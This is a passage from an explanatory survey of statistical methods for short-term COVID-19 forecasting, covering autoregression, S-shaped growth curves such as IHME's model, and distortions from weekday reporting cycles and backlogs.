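In *Forecasting the novel coronavirus COVID-19*, Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020) picked their model by judgement. They report that an additive trend sometimes fitted better, but they preferred to err on the high side because they considered underestimating a pandemic more dangerous than overestimating it.

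The first forecast was 209,000 cases for 10 February, with a 90% interval from 38,000 to 534,000, far above the actual total of just under 43,000. The errors at the end of the next three rounds were 7.7%, 6.2% and 12.1%, and those in the last four of the twelve rounds were below 3%.

These errors are percentages of the running total of cases. In the third round, the forecast for 1 March was 83,000 and the outcome was 88,000. The total had risen by only about 13,000 in those ten days, so the 6.2% error was roughly 40% of the new cases. The fourth round's error was also about 40% of the new cases. In the eleventh round, the researchers expected the total to rise by 24%, so an error of 3% in the total is about 15% of the new cases, which is decent but much less impressive. Petropoulos and colleagues also tabulated errors relative to new cases, but they described the model's accuracy mainly by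 the errors in the totals.

The intervals were far too wide. In eleven of the twelve rounds, both outcomes fell inside the 50% interval, when about six would have been right. On 21 May, with 5 million confirmed cases, the model gave a 5% chance of more than 15 million ten days later. The researchers defended this by pointing out that cases had grown at least 2.4-fold in three of the previous eleven rounds, and by arguing that it is better to prepare for too much than too little. That is a reasonable way to plan, but planners can add a safety margin to an accurate range themselves. If the range is already inflated by an unknown amount, they can't easily correct it.

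Worldwide totals can also hide new outbreaks, because a small outbreak that doubles every few days hardly affects a total dominated by a large one until it is large itself. During February the Chinese epidemic slowed while small outbreaks grew in South Korea, Iran and Italy. Petropoulos and Makridakis recalled that the slower trend had made it seem there would be no serious problems outside mainland China. In the fifth round they also forecast China and the rest of the world separately, which hardly changed the central forecast (207,000 instead of 210,000) but narrowed the range considerably.

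The researchers attributed several overestimates to successful measures against the virus, and said a forecast of what would happen if nothing changed could still be useful. But such a forecast is a scenario, so overestimating no longer counts against the model.

### Letting past data choose the trend

An autoregression forecasts a count from earlier counts of the same series, and estimates how much weight each should have. With the current weekly count and those of one and two weeks before, it is

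$$\hat y_{T+h}=\alpha_h+\beta_{0,h}\,y_T+\beta_{1,h}\,y_{T-1}+\beta_{2,h}\,y_{T-2}$$

The simpler forecasts are special cases of this regression. For one week ahead, setting $\beta_0=1$ and the other coefficients to zero repeats the latest count. Setting $\beta_0=2$ and $\beta_1=-1$ gives the straight-line forecast, and $\beta_0=1.2$ alone gives growth of 20%. If on average 40% of a week's change carried over into the next week in past data, the fitted coefficients will be near 1.4 and −0.4. In the example region, these give 1,280 cases next week, which is between the repeated count and the straight-line forecast.

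In *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) used this equation to forecast cases in 306 American hospital regions, each a group of counties served by the same hospitals. They worked with cases per 100,000 people averaged over seven days, and fitted a separate equation for each horizon from 7 to 21 days. They trained on only the latest 21 days but pooled all the regions, which gave 6,426 data points. Pooling makes estimates from a short window much less noisy, but it gives every region the same coefficients, even if cases are behaving differently in some of them. The data points are also far from independent, since the averages for two successive days share six days of reports.

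To get prediction intervals, the researchers used quantile regression, which fits a separate equation for each quantile. For the 90% quantile, the penalty is 0.9 for each case by which the forecast is too low and 0.1 for each case by which it is too high. The total penalty is smallest when about one outcome in ten lies above the forecast. The sum of these penalties over all the quantiles equals the weighted interval score (WIS) up to a constant factor, so the researchers fitted the model by minimizing the same measure they later used to score it. Separately fitted quantiles can cross, with the 90% quantile below the 75% one, and the researchers sorted them when this happened.

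McDonald and colleagues report that this basic model was competitive with many of the leading case forecasts in the US hub. Their group, Delphi at Carnegie Mellon University, had its own autoregressive model in the hub, CMU-TimeSeries. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* says that the group had submitted state and county forecasts of cases and deaths since July 2020, and that some of its forecasting systems also used surveys and medical claims.

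Autoregressions become unstable when they include many past counts, because successive counts are so similar. Coefficients of 5 and −4 on two neighbouring weeks may fit the past about as well as 1 and 0, but they give wild forecasts once the weeks differ. Ridge regression discourages this by adding a penalty on large coefficients to the squared errors:

$$\sum_t\Big(y_{t+h}-\alpha-\sum_j\beta_j\,y_{t-j}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j\beta_j^2$$

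A higher $\lambda$ makes the coefficients smaller and the forecasts steadier, but slower to follow a real change. Forecasters usually choose $\lambda$ by testing several values on data they left out of the fit. The University of Michigan submitted a ridge regression to the US hub under the name UMich-RidgeTfReg.

How much a penalty on the coefficients helps depends on how much data there is for each coefficient. McDonald and colleagues penalized the absolute size of the coefficients, a method closely related to ridge regression, and generally saw no improvement, but they had thousands of data points for at most six coefficients. A model with twenty past counts for a single state would have more to gain. *Nowcasting of COVID-19 confirmed cases*, a review by Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), lists a Brazilian study in which ridge regression and several other methods had errors below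 6.9%, but those were forecasts of cumulative cases, where a low percentage error is easy to reach.

The choice of window also matters for autoregressions, because coefficients that suit a rising wave are too high for a falling one. *Global short-term forecasting of COVID-19 cases* (Oliveira and Moral, 2021) lets the coefficient change over time instead of refitting the model in a moving window, and forecasts up to seven days ahead.

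### New forecasts several times a week

Jurgen Doornik, Jennifer Castle and David Hendry, economists at Oxford, forecast running totals of COVID-19 cases and deaths only about a week ahead. They made their first forecasts with data up to 16 March 2020 and published them online from 20 March. They updated the forecasts about four times a week and eventually covered some 50 countries, all the US states and more than 300 English local authorities.

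In *Short-term forecasting of the Coronavirus Pandemic*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2020) split the logged data into overlapping windows rather than choosing one, and allow the trend to bend on any day in each. An algorithm keeps only the bends that the data support, and they average the resulting trends across all windows. Simply continuing such a flexible trend would produce wild forecasts, so they extend it with an average of three small time-series models and dampen its growth. They forecast the leftover fluctuations separately and add them to the extended trend.

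They also published a second forecast, which averages eight versions of the first. Half use a less flexible trend, and the versions start from each of the last four days of data to reduce the influence of any one odd day. The earliest prediction intervals were much too wide, and the researchers soon narrowed them. On the forecast page, *COVID-19 short-term forecasts* (2020), they called the ranges "some indication of uncertainty" and said they did not know how reliable they were. By 24 March they noted there that some forecasts were starting to come out too high, as they had expected to happen once growth slowed. They then added a separate set of forecasts that followed the shape of the Chinese epidemic after its peak.

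Castle and colleagues compared their forecasts of weekly deaths with those of Imperial College London, which averaged three or four epidemic models. The comparison covered 104 pairs of forecasts, each pair for a single country and week.

| Week ending in 2020 | Pairs | Mean absolute error, Imperial | Mean absolute error, Oxford | Percentage error, Imperial | Percentage error, Oxford |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
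| Up to 4 April | 29 | 1,072 | 629 | 75% | 41% |
| 11 April | 23 | 1,912 | 661 | 91% | 31% |
| 18 April | 24 | 372 | 372 | 35% | 30% |
| 25 April | 28 | 946 | 950 | 33% | 27% |

The percentages are relative to weekly deaths. For the week ending 11 April, Imperial forecast 13,900 deaths in the United Kingdom and Oxford forecast 8,457. The reported number was 5,562. Imperial published its forecasts for the earliest weeks after those weeks had ended, so any hindsight would have made them more accurate.

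The simple method clearly did better while the first wave was accelerating and as it began to slow. After that, the absolute errors were the same. A few large countries dominate those averages, and forecasts for neighbouring countries in the same week tend to have similar errors, so the 104 pairs provide much less evidence than 104 independent pairs would. Both teams were overconfident. Imperial's 95% intervals contained 65% of the outcomes, and Oxford's 80% intervals contained 60%.

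The later comparison, in *Modeling and forecasting the COVID-19 pandemic time-series data* (Doornik, Castle and Hendry, 2021), covers more models. It compares the paper's one-week forecasts for US states with those the CDC published from many teams. The next table gives the median absolute percentage error, this time relative to the running total.

| Target and period | Oxford main forecast | Oxford average forecast | Hub ensemble | Average model |
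|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, May to July 2020 | 1.87% | 1.91% | 1.72% | 2.92% |
| Deaths, August 2020 to January 2021 | 0.97% | 0.89% | 0.85% | 1.16% |
| Cases, August 2020 to January 2021 | 1.34% | 1.37% | 0.94% | 1.37% |

For deaths, the main forecast ranked 4th of 16 and later 11th of 30. For cases it ranked only 19th of 29.

Fresher data may account for part of this difference. The Oxford team published its forecasts on the day it downloaded the data, while many other models probably took longer to run. For deaths, the comparison used the totals that teams had submitted, so a team with older data started from an outdated total. For cases, the CDC files contained only weekly counts. Doornik and colleagues added these to the latest observed total, so every model started from the same point, and their own advantage disappeared. A fast method helps a forecaster use the latest data, but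 that is separate from predicting the trend well.

The Oxford team also compared its forecasts with those of Los Alamos National Laboratory for six Latin American countries from May to December 2020. Seven days ahead, the median error for total deaths was 0.67% for Oxford and 0.99% for Los Alamos. One day ahead, Los Alamos was slightly better. Oxford adjusted for weekday patterns from July and Los Alamos only from November, which probably explains some of the gap. Since the Oxford forecasts ended after about a week, none of these comparisons tests the method at two to four weeks, where continuing a trend is riskier.

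### Forecasting deaths from earlier cases

Past deaths are not the only data a regression can use. The simplest addition is earlier cases. If $i_t$ is the number of cases and $d_t$ the number of deaths on day $t$, a forecaster can estimate the ratio

$$m_t=\frac{d_t}{i_{t-14}}$$

and multiply recent cases by it. Doornik and colleagues use this 14-day delay, which agrees with other estimates of the time from test to death. If the ratio is 2% and 20,000 people tested positive in the latest week, the forecast is 400 deaths in the week that ends 14 days later. Up to that horizon, the forecaster doesn't need to predict any cases.

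The ratio of deaths to reported cases can change even when an infected person's probability of dying stays the same. Suppose the region expands testing and finds 30,000 cases a week among the same number of infected people. About 400 of those infected people will still die, but the old ratio gives a forecast of 600. The two-week delay that lets the forecaster predict deaths from cases also means that the new ratio won't show in the data until those deaths are reported.

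In the United States, the ratio of deaths to reported cases fell steadily until early July 2020 and then levelled off. In the European Union it fell more erratically and was edging up again by the end of the year. *The Global Case-Fatality Rate of COVID-19 Has Been Declining Since May 2020* describes a worldwide decline. Doornik and colleagues name more testing and better treatment as likely reasons for the fall. The ages of those infected also affect the ratio. When universities reopened, many students tested positive but very few died. Less testing, pressure on intensive care or a deadlier variant would raise the ratio. When the researchers replaced the high British ratio of spring 2020 with a lower hypothetical one, the implied peak in cases was about twice as high as the reported peak and came two weeks earlier.

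A fault in the case data also affects the forecast of deaths. In June 2020 Chile added cases to its total without correcting the counts for earlier days, so cases appeared to surge. The Los Alamos model calculates deaths from cases, so its forecasts of Chilean deaths jumped too, although reported deaths did not.

### Surveys, searches and medical claims

People forecasting cases can look for signs that come before a positive test. Someone who loses their sense of smell may search for the symptom online or visit a doctor before any laboratory reports a result. McDonald and colleagues tested five such indicators by adding each one's current value, and its values 7 and 14 days earlier, to their autoregression.

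Three of the indicators came from American medical insurance claims. Two measured the share of outpatient visits for COVID-like symptoms, using different sets of claims, and the other measured the share of visits with confirmed COVID-19. The fourth came from a survey run with Facebook and estimated how many people knew someone in their community who was sick. The fifth was the volume of Google searches about loss of smell or taste.

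The test ran from 9 June to 31 December 2020. For each day, the researchers trained the models on the data available that day, before later corrections. Training and forecasting with the corrected data made the scores look up to 10% better and changed the models' ranking.

Most of the indicators improved the forecasts slightly. The best model's average WIS was only about 20% better than the naive baseline's at short horizons and about 10% better at three weeks, and part of that gain came from the autoregression itself. The confirmed-COVID claims and one of the two symptom measures helped most at short horizons, and the survey helped most at long ones. The other symptom measure barely improved the forecasts, probably because insurers kept adding late claims to it.

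The indicators contained real information about future cases. When the researchers replaced them with random values drawn from each indicator's own history, the improvement vanished. This ruled out the possibility that adding any extra variable would have helped by making the regression more stable.

Adding data such as medical claims and Google searches to a plain autoregression improved forecasts mainly when cases were flat or falling. When cases were rising by at least 25% a week, and forecasters would have most needed help, the medical claims often made the forecasts worse, and only the Google searches improved on the autoregression on average. But the researchers treated the search data as available immediately, while Google had published none before September 2020 and then released them at least a week late. They reasonably argued that Google could avoid this delay, but nobody forecasting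 in 2020 could have had that improvement.

The benefit of adding an indicator was also less clear for whole states than for hospital regions. State counts are less noisy, so the plain autoregression already forecasts them better, and an extra indicator improves the forecast less.

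## What happens when an S-shaped curve is fitted to the total?

An S-shaped curve fitted to the running total of deaths climbs slowly, then quickly, and then levels off at a ceiling, so it always has a peak in new deaths, which extending a recent rise never produces. The ceiling gives the forecaster a final death toll as well as next week's count. Early in a wave, the data contain very little information about that final toll, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the choice of curve.

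### The logistic and Gompertz curves

The logistic curve for a running total $C(t)$ is

$$C(t)=\frac{K}{1+Ae^{-rt}}$$

The ceiling $K$ is the total when the wave is over, $r$ is the growth rate at the start, and $A$ sets the timing. New cases peak at $t=\ln(A)/r$, when the total is half of $K$, and then decline as a mirror image of the rise. The relative growth rate of the total $C$ is $r(1-C/K)$, which falls linearly as $C$ rises towards $K$.

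The Gompertz curve is

$$C(t)=K\exp\left(-\ln\!\left(\frac{K}{C_0}\right)e^{-at}\right)$$

Here $C_0$ is the starting total and $a$ is how fast the growth rate declines. If $a$ is 0.1 per week, the total's growth rate drops by about 10% every week. New cases peak when the total reaches 37% of $K$, so they fall more slowly than they rise.

The logistic and Gompertz curves belong to a larger family of growth curves. *Choosing a growth curve to model the Covid-19 outbreak* (2020) compares several of them and finds that all fit the data well. But curves that fit well can still imply different final totals. If new cases peak when the total is 50,000, the logistic curve implies a final total of 100,000 and the Gompertz curve implies about 136,000.

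### Why early data cannot reveal the ceiling

Before the peak, even curves of the same type can fit the data with very different ceilings. The table shows two logistic curves, one with $K=10{,}000$, $A=101$ and $r=0.525$ per week, and the other with $K=100{,}000$, $A=999$ and $r=0.5$ per week.

| Week | New cases, ceiling 10,000 | New cases, ceiling 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 65 |
| 2 | 111 | 107 |
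| 3 | 181 | 175 |
| 4 | 292 | 288 |
| 5 | 454 | 471 |
| 6 | 674 | 766 |
| 9 | 1,298 | 3,084 |

Over the first five weeks the curves never differ by more than 4%, well within the usual noise in weekly counts. A forecaster in week 5 cannot choose between them, although one wave will end up ten times as large as the other. By week 5 the total is about 1,200, or 12% of the lower ceiling and 1.2% of the higher one. Growth on the curve with the lower ceiling has therefore slowed by 12%, but that curve's slightly higher starting rate hides the slowdown.

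How much this matters in practice depends on how far ahead one forecasts. The forecasts differ by only 14% for next week, but by a factor of more than two for week 9.

Statisticians call this an identifiability problem, and it also affects mechanistic models. Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, studied a simple compartmental model and found that the data often allow only a poor estimate of the final size but a much better one of the initial growth rate. When a forecaster fits a curve to running totals, the correlated errors described earlier also make the intervals too narrow, so the forecaster may not notice the problem.

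### Why the curve cannot show a second wave

New cases on a logistic or Gompertz curve rise once and fall once. By week 16, the curve with the ceiling of 10,000 can rise by only 222 more cases. If a new wave then brings 500 cases a week, the total passes the ceiling within days.

The forecaster can refit the curve with a higher ceiling, but a single S-curve will not describe two waves and the quiet weeks between them well. Adding a second S-curve works better for past data. Forecasting with it runs into the original difficulty, because the new wave has its own ceiling that can't be determined from the first few weeks.

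### IHME's bell curve

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington released the best-known forecast of this kind on 26 March 2020. It covered deaths and hospital demand in every US state for the next four months, and the White House cited it. The first version predicted about 81,000 US deaths in total.

IHME's technical description, *Appendix B* (2020), gives the curve. Daily deaths follow a bell shape,

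$$D'(t)=\frac{p\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,e^{-\alpha^2(t-\beta)^2}$$

and the total $D(t)$ is therefore an S-curve with ceiling $p$. The peak comes at time $\beta$, and a higher $\alpha$ makes the wave steeper and shorter. IHME had also tried the logistic curve, but the bell shape fitted better.

Most states were still far from their peak, so their own data could not determine $p$ or $\beta$. IHME took the missing information from places where the epidemic was further along. It counted the days between a threshold death rate and the start of measures such as school closures and stay-at-home orders, and assumed that this delay affected the peak much as it had in Wuhan. As more places peaked, IHME added their data. In the data for 10 April, a program flagged 31 of 107 places as likely to have peaked, and experts narrowed these down to 19.

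This is a sensible way to deal with the identifiability problem if the borrowed waves resemble the new one. Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020), in *Caution Warranted*, doubted that they did. China had imposed stricter measures than other countries, after only 17 deaths, and the model assumed that distancing would work equally well everywhere and stay in force. They also pointed out that the forecasts were unstable, as the forecast of deaths in New York rose from 10,243 on 27 March to 15,546 on 30 March. They concluded that the model might be reliable only for the short term.

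### How often the next-day intervals were right

The short-term forecasts did badly too. *Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared IHME's 95% intervals for the next day's deaths with the deaths each state then reported. The table gives the share of states whose reported deaths fell inside the interval.

| Version | Dates checked | Coverage on each date |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 30 and 31 March, 1 and 2 April | 27%, 33%, 24%, 49% |
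| April updates | 4, 8, 13, 17, 28 and 29 April | 74%, 82%, 84%, 100%, 94%, 94% |
| Major revision | 2 May | 45% |

The direction of the misses changed from day to day. On Monday 30 March, reported deaths were below the interval in 47% of states, and on Tuesday they were above it in 51%. An error in the trend would not reverse overnight, so much of this was probably noise in daily reporting. IHME's first intervals left out that noise and covered only the uncertainty about the smooth curve, assuming its shape was right.

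In early April, IHME changed its method. It withheld the latest part of each place's data, forecast it from the rest, and used the size of the errors to set the intervals. This improved the intervals, which now reflected how the model had performed, but not the central forecasts. The intervals also became very wide. Based on the errors that IHME published, a place with ten days of data would get a 95% interval for the next day from about a quarter of the central forecast to about four times it. *Curating a COVID-19 data repository and forecasting county-level death counts* (2020) credits the new intervals with more than 95% coverage, but Marchant and colleagues found coverage that high on only one of the six April dates they checked.

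*A Case Study in Model Failure* (Chin, Samia and colleagues, 2020) checked forecasts for New York State alone, one to 14 days ahead. Five of its authors had also worked on the earlier check, so the two checks are independent of IHME but not of each other. For forecasts made in the last week of March, 45.7% of outcomes fell outside the 95% intervals. In April, 26% did, even though the intervals were 300 to 2,000 daily deaths wide.

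### Why IHME added a transmission model

By early April, IHME expected about 60,000 deaths, with the first wave ending in May. *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* (2021) stresses that this was a forecast for the first wave, and IHME had assumed that distancing measures would stay in place. But lifting those measures cannot explain why the forecast was too low, because the country had already reported more than 68,000 deaths by 4 May. Death usually comes weeks after infection, so most of these people had caught the virus before reopening in any state could have had much effect.

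A more likely explanation is the shape of the curve. A symmetric bell curve falls as fast as it rises, but many real waves had flat tops or slow declines. In late April the model predicted that New York would need no intensive-care beds for COVID-19 by mid-May. IHME had already tried to correct the shape on 17 April by adding up 13 bell curves with peaks two days apart. These peaks all lay within 12 days of the original one, so the sum could describe a broad peak but not a new summer wave.

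The last forecast before the change was 72,433 deaths by 4 August, according to the news site GeekWire. That would have been only about 4,400 more deaths in three months. Etzioni (2020) remarked in *Giving Models and Modelers a Bad Name* that the forecast obviously had to be replaced quickly.

On 4 May IHME combined the curve with a compartmental model and raised its forecast to 134,475 deaths, with a range from 95,092 to 242,890. IHME (2020) said it made the change because it expected 31 states to ease their restrictions by 11 May. A transmission model could predict a resurgence when people had more contact, but the bell curve could only go down after its peak.

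IHME kept using its curve for a time after adopting a compartmental model. According to *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*, IHME first fitted the compartmental model to death rates estimated by the curve, then replaced the curve with more flexible curves called splines after 26 May. The change did not fix the forecast intervals. The major revision's intervals for 4 May, forecast three days ahead, contained the reported number of deaths in only 23% of states, and 71% of states reported fewer deaths than the interval's lower limit. A later section covers the scores of IHME's subsequent models.

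### Letting the growth rate drift

Andrew Harvey and Paul Kattuman at Cambridge kept the Gompertz curve but removed its fixed path. On a Gompertz curve, the logarithm of the total's growth rate falls along a straight line. If $Y_t$ is the total on day $t$, $y_t$ the new cases and $g_t=y_t/Y_{t-1}$, then

$$\ln g_t=\delta+\gamma t$$

where $\gamma$ is negative and equals $-a$ in the earlier formula. Harvey and Kattuman (2021), in *A farewell to R*, let both the level and the slope of this line change every day:

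$$\ln g_t=\delta_t+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \delta_t=\delta_{t-1}+\gamma_{t-1},\qquad \gamma_t=\gamma_{t-1}+\zeta_t$$

The term $\varepsilon_t$ is noise in the day's count, and $\zeta_t$ is a change in the slope. The forecaster sets the typical size of these changes relative to the noise. At the default setting, the model estimates the slope roughly by comparing the latest four days with the 17 days before them. The model can also include weekday effects.

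The method forecasts by extending the latest line. New cases grow at about the rate $g_t+\gamma_t$ per day, so they peak when $g_t$ has fallen to $-\gamma_t$. There is still a ceiling as long as $\gamma_t$ is negative, but it changes with every new count, and the forecaster doesn't have to believe it is correct.

In Florida's second wave, for example, the estimated slope turned positive in early June 2020, which a fixed Gompertz curve does not allow, and kept rising until the end of the month. With data up to 19 July, the estimates were $g=0.034$ and $\gamma=-0.031$. Cases were then growing by 0.3% a day, and the formula gives a peak three days later. By 12 August $g$ had fallen to 0.011, so cases were falling by about 2% a day.

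There is little published evidence on accuracy. For England, Harvey and Kattuman plotted a two-week forecast from 5 February 2021 that followed the decline and the weekday pattern well, but they gave no error figure. *Forecasting epidemic trajectories* (Ashby, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) reports errors for a forecast of daily cases in the South African province of Gauteng from 20 April 2021. The mean absolute percentage error, measured on new cases rather than the running total, was 13.9% over the first seven days and 27% over all 14. This is a single forecast with no naive baseline for comparison, and the researchers warn that the method's forecast bands are not calibrated prediction intervals.

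The method is weakest at the start of a wave. While the slope is positive, extending the line would give forecasts that grow faster and faster without limit, so Harvey and Kattuman advise against forecasting from it. Ashby and colleagues restart the running total from zero once the slope is more than two standard errors above zero, and begin the new wave with a constant growth rate.

They date this warning in Gauteng to 1 May 2021, but they calculated the slope from data up to 25 June. With data ending on 3 May, their slope was 0.060 with a standard error of 0.033. That is only 1.8 standard errors above zero, so someone using the rule at the time would have had to wait longer.

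### When curve fitting is safe

An S-curve is safest for describing a wave that has already ended, because its ceiling is then an observed number. *Analysis of the Different Approaches Adopted in the Italian Regions* uses the logistic curve this way, to divide finished regional epidemics into phases.

The curve's ceiling hardly matters for forecasts of a week or so. When a forecaster refits the curve often, its main use is to let the predicted growth slow gradually. It can do this reasonably well during a single wave if behaviour and testing stay about the same, particularly once growth has clearly slowed. *GrowthPredict*, a guide to software for such curves, also describes their performance as competitive for outbreaks with a single peak. As with a plain regression, the intervals should come from the errors of past forecasts.

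A forecaster should not use a fixed S-curve to predict the final total while growth is still fast, or to forecast several weeks ahead when restrictions are about to end. Letting the slope vary over time helps the forecasts recover after a new wave begins, but it can't predict the wave before counts start to rise.

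## How do weekday patterns, backlogs and revisions distort the counts?

Any method that extends a recent trend depends heavily on the last few counts, which are usually the least reliable. Health offices report less at weekends and close on public holidays. They also publish old cases in batches and correct numbers already published. In a regression, any of this can look like a change in the epidemic.

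### A flat week that seems to collapse

Suppose a region has 700 cases every week and reports 120 on each weekday and 50 on each weekend day. On Sunday evening, a forecaster fits a straight line to the last three counts, 120, 50 and 50. The line falls by 35 cases a day, giving 3 cases for Monday and a negative number for Tuesday, although the weekly total has not changed. On Tuesday evening, a line fitted to the last three counts, 50, 120 and 120, rises by 35 cases a day. Extended for a week, it gives about 1,900 cases instead of 700.

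Fitting the line to a longer window reduces the error, but slowly. A line fitted to one full week, Monday to Sunday, still falls by 12.5 cases a day because the two low days come at the end, and it predicts only 88 cases for the next week. A line fitted to four full weeks predicts 606, which is 13% too low.

Doornik and colleagues found that errors in the Los Alamos forecasts of Brazilian deaths for September and October 2020, before the laboratory added a weekday adjustment, depended on the day the forecast began. Forecasts that began on a Monday started from the weekly low and were consistently too low, while those that began on a Thursday started from a midweek high and were too high.

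### Where the weekly cycle comes from

*Periodic Oscillations in Daily Reported Infections and Deaths for Coronavirus Disease 2019* describes a cycle of about one week in counts from the United States, Germany, Canada, Italy, Brazil and the United Kingdom. Researchers disagreed about the cause. Some suspected that different generations mix more at weekends, or that hospital care is worse then. *Oscillatory Dynamics in Infectivity and Death Rates of COVID-19* calls differences in measuring and reporting the most obvious cause, but also proposes a biological one.

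Bergman, Sella and colleagues (2020), in *Oscillations in U.S. COVID-19 Incidence and Mortality Data Reflect Diagnostic and Reporting*, compared explanations for the 7.0-day cycle in US cases and deaths. In New York City, the number of tests was lowest on Sundays and highest on Wednesdays and Thursdays. The researchers divided each day's tests and positive results by their seven-day averages to remove the longer trend, and found a correlation between the two of 0.96 in New York City and 0.83 in Los Angeles. The share of tests that came back positive had no clear weekly cycle in either city, and neither did deaths counted by date of death.

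Gallagher, Creswell and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to 200 countries in *Identification and attribution of weekly periodic biases in global epidemiological time series*. They divided each day's count by the average of the seven days around it. The main pattern was low counts on Saturdays and Sundays. In Israel, where the weekend is Friday and Saturday, the low counts fell on those days. Some countries caught up on Monday alone, while others took the whole working week.

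Gallagher and colleagues had UK death counts by date of report and by the date of death on the death certificate. The counts varied strongly with the weekday when sorted by date of report (test statistic 356, p < 0.01) but not when sorted by date of death (test statistic 6, p = 0.42). Because both series describe largely the same people, this is strong evidence that the weekday pattern in UK deaths came from reporting. The evidence for cases is weaker. People choose when to get tested, and because the time from infection to test varies, a real weekend rise in infections would be blurred in the case counts.

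A forecaster can correct for the weekly cycle without knowing its cause, but has to notice when the cycle changes. The European Union's case counts had no weekly pattern in March and April 2020, a regular one in May and June, and a more complicated one from July, when Spain stopped reporting at weekends.

### Holidays, backlogs and corrections

Weekly totals remove the weekday cycle, because every week contains one of each day, but they don't remove the distortions from backlogs and revisions. In the table, the region still has 700 true cases every week, and each row shows the three simple forecasts for the following week.

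| What happened | Last two weekly counts | Repeat | Straight line | Constant growth | Next reported count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A holiday delays 200 reports | 700, 500 | 500 | 300 | 357 | 900 |
| The delayed reports arrive | 500, 900 | 900 | 1,300 | 1,620 | 700 |
| A laboratory sends 1,400 old cases | 700, 2,100 | 2,100 | 3,500 | 6,300 | 700 |
| The authority removes 300 duplicates | 700, 400 | 400 | 100 | 229 | 700 |

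Repeating the latest count comes closest in every row. A trend method uses the faulty count in both its starting point and its slope, which makes the error larger. This is one reason the naive baseline is harder to beat than it looks.

Holiday gaps are the easiest of these distortions to foresee. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* reports artificial dips in US cases around Thanksgiving and New Year, when health departments usually close. The measures based on medical claims spiked on the same dates, because people postpone routine visits over the holidays, which raises the share of visits that are for COVID-19. Authorities never corrected some of the holiday dips and peaks in the records. To score well, a forecaster must then predict the dip, even though the epidemic did not slow.

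Backlogs are harder to foresee than weekday patterns. On 16 July 2020 San Antonio reported 4,810 cases that technical problems had kept out of the counts over the previous two weeks. In England, an outdated spreadsheet format left almost 16,000 cases unreported between 25 September and 2 October 2020, and officials added them on 3 and 4 October. Estimates of the reproduction number based on four-day sums fell and then rose sharply. Doornik and colleagues think the error may have hidden a real rise just as the second wave was getting established.

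The naive baseline repeats a backlog in full in its forecasts. According to *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, the US hub's baseline tended to make its large errors in forecasting deaths after a state had reported many old deaths at once. The other models mostly made no unusual errors at these times, so their teams had probably adjusted for such counts. But leaving out individual odd or revised observations hardly changed the models' ranking, so backlogs alone don't explain why most models beat the baseline.

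Corrections can produce negative counts. If the authority in the example removes 300 duplicates on a Wednesday, that day's count falls from 120 to −180. Spain once reported a large negative number of deaths and partly reversed it a month later. A regression on logarithms cannot use a negative count. If the forecaster replaces it with zero, the daily counts no longer add up to the official total.

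Authorities also revise past counts without leaving a visible jump. McDonald and colleagues show that the case data for the hospital region around Charlotte, North Carolina, contained a spike until 19 October 2020, when a correction lowered it and changed the earlier counts too. The spike that forecasters had to deal with that month does not appear in the data available today.

### Remedies and what they cost

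Weekly totals are the simplest remedy for weekday patterns, and the hubs used them as forecast targets. But they give a forecaster one data point per week instead of seven, and leave up to six days of newer reports unused until the week is complete.

A seven-day average updates every day and also removes the weekday cycle:

$$\bar y_t=\frac17\sum_{k=0}^{6}y_{t-k}$$

A trailing seven-day average describes the middle of the week it covers, so it is about three days old. If cases rise steadily and then fall at the same rate, the average peaks three days late. If cases grow by 10% a day, the average is 24% below the current level. Averaging also spreads out backlogs. San Antonio's backlog of 4,810 cases raised the average by 687 for a week, which looks much more like a real outbreak than a one-day spike does.

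Comparing each day with the same weekday one week earlier removes the weekday cycle without averaging. In the flat region, Friday's 120 minus last Friday's 120 is zero, which is correct. But the difference between two noisy counts is noisier than either count, and it measures change over a whole week. A backlog distorts the comparison twice, creating a false rise when it is reported and a false fall a week later.

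A forecaster can also estimate the weekday effects within the regression:

$$\log y_t=a+rt+w_{d(t)}+\varepsilon_t$$

Here $w_{d(t)}$ is the effect of the weekday on which day $t$ falls. In the flat region, with Monday as the reference, the weekend effect is $\log(50/120)$, meaning a weekend day's count is 42% of a Monday's, and the growth rate $r$ is correctly zero. This method can use the latest day's count immediately, but it needs several weeks of data to estimate six extra coefficients and becomes inaccurate when a country changes its reporting days. Doornik and colleagues reduced this risk by estimating the pattern in short moving windows and carrying the previous week's weekday effects forward.

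Forecasters can deal with backlogs by removing outliers, but a sudden high count on the latest day may be a backlog or the start of a surge, and they may have to wait several days to find out which. The cases in a backlog are also real and belong to earlier dates. Unless the forecaster adds them back to those dates, the counts for the earlier weeks will be too low and the measured growth since then will be too high.

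Nowcasting means estimating what an incomplete recent count will be once the late reports are in. Suppose a region has 100 positive tests every day, sorted by the date of the test. By Thursday evening it has received 90 of Tuesday's results, 70 of Wednesday's and 40 of Thursday's. A line fitted to these counts falls by 25 a day. *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance* warns about such false declines. If past data show that 40% of results usually arrive on the day of the test, the forecaster can divide Thursday's 40 by 0.4 to get the full count of 100.

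*Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams* (Tang, Rumack and colleagues, 2025) uses quantile regression to estimate revised counts from early reports. The inputs include the latest seven-day average, the weekday and the size of recent revisions. In Massachusetts, more than 90% of the cases for a given date arrived within seven days. One day after the date, the uncorrected figure differed from the count two weeks later by a factor of about 13 on average. The error score of the corrected estimates corresponded to roughly 13%. Most of the benefit came in the first few days. The corrections became less accurate during the Omicron wave, when reporting delays changed abruptly.

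Nowcasting works best when reporting delays are regular. Medical claims have regular delays, and typically take about 30 days to come within 5% of their final values. Large revisions to official case and death counts often come from an audit or a cleared backlog in a single state, and can't be predicted from past delays.

### A smoothed trend for most of the world

*Trend estimation and short-term forecasting of COVID-19 cases and deaths worldwide* (Krymova, Béjar and colleagues, 2022) combines several of these remedies in a five-step method that forecasts a week ahead. The method ran on a public dashboard for more than 200 countries and territories.

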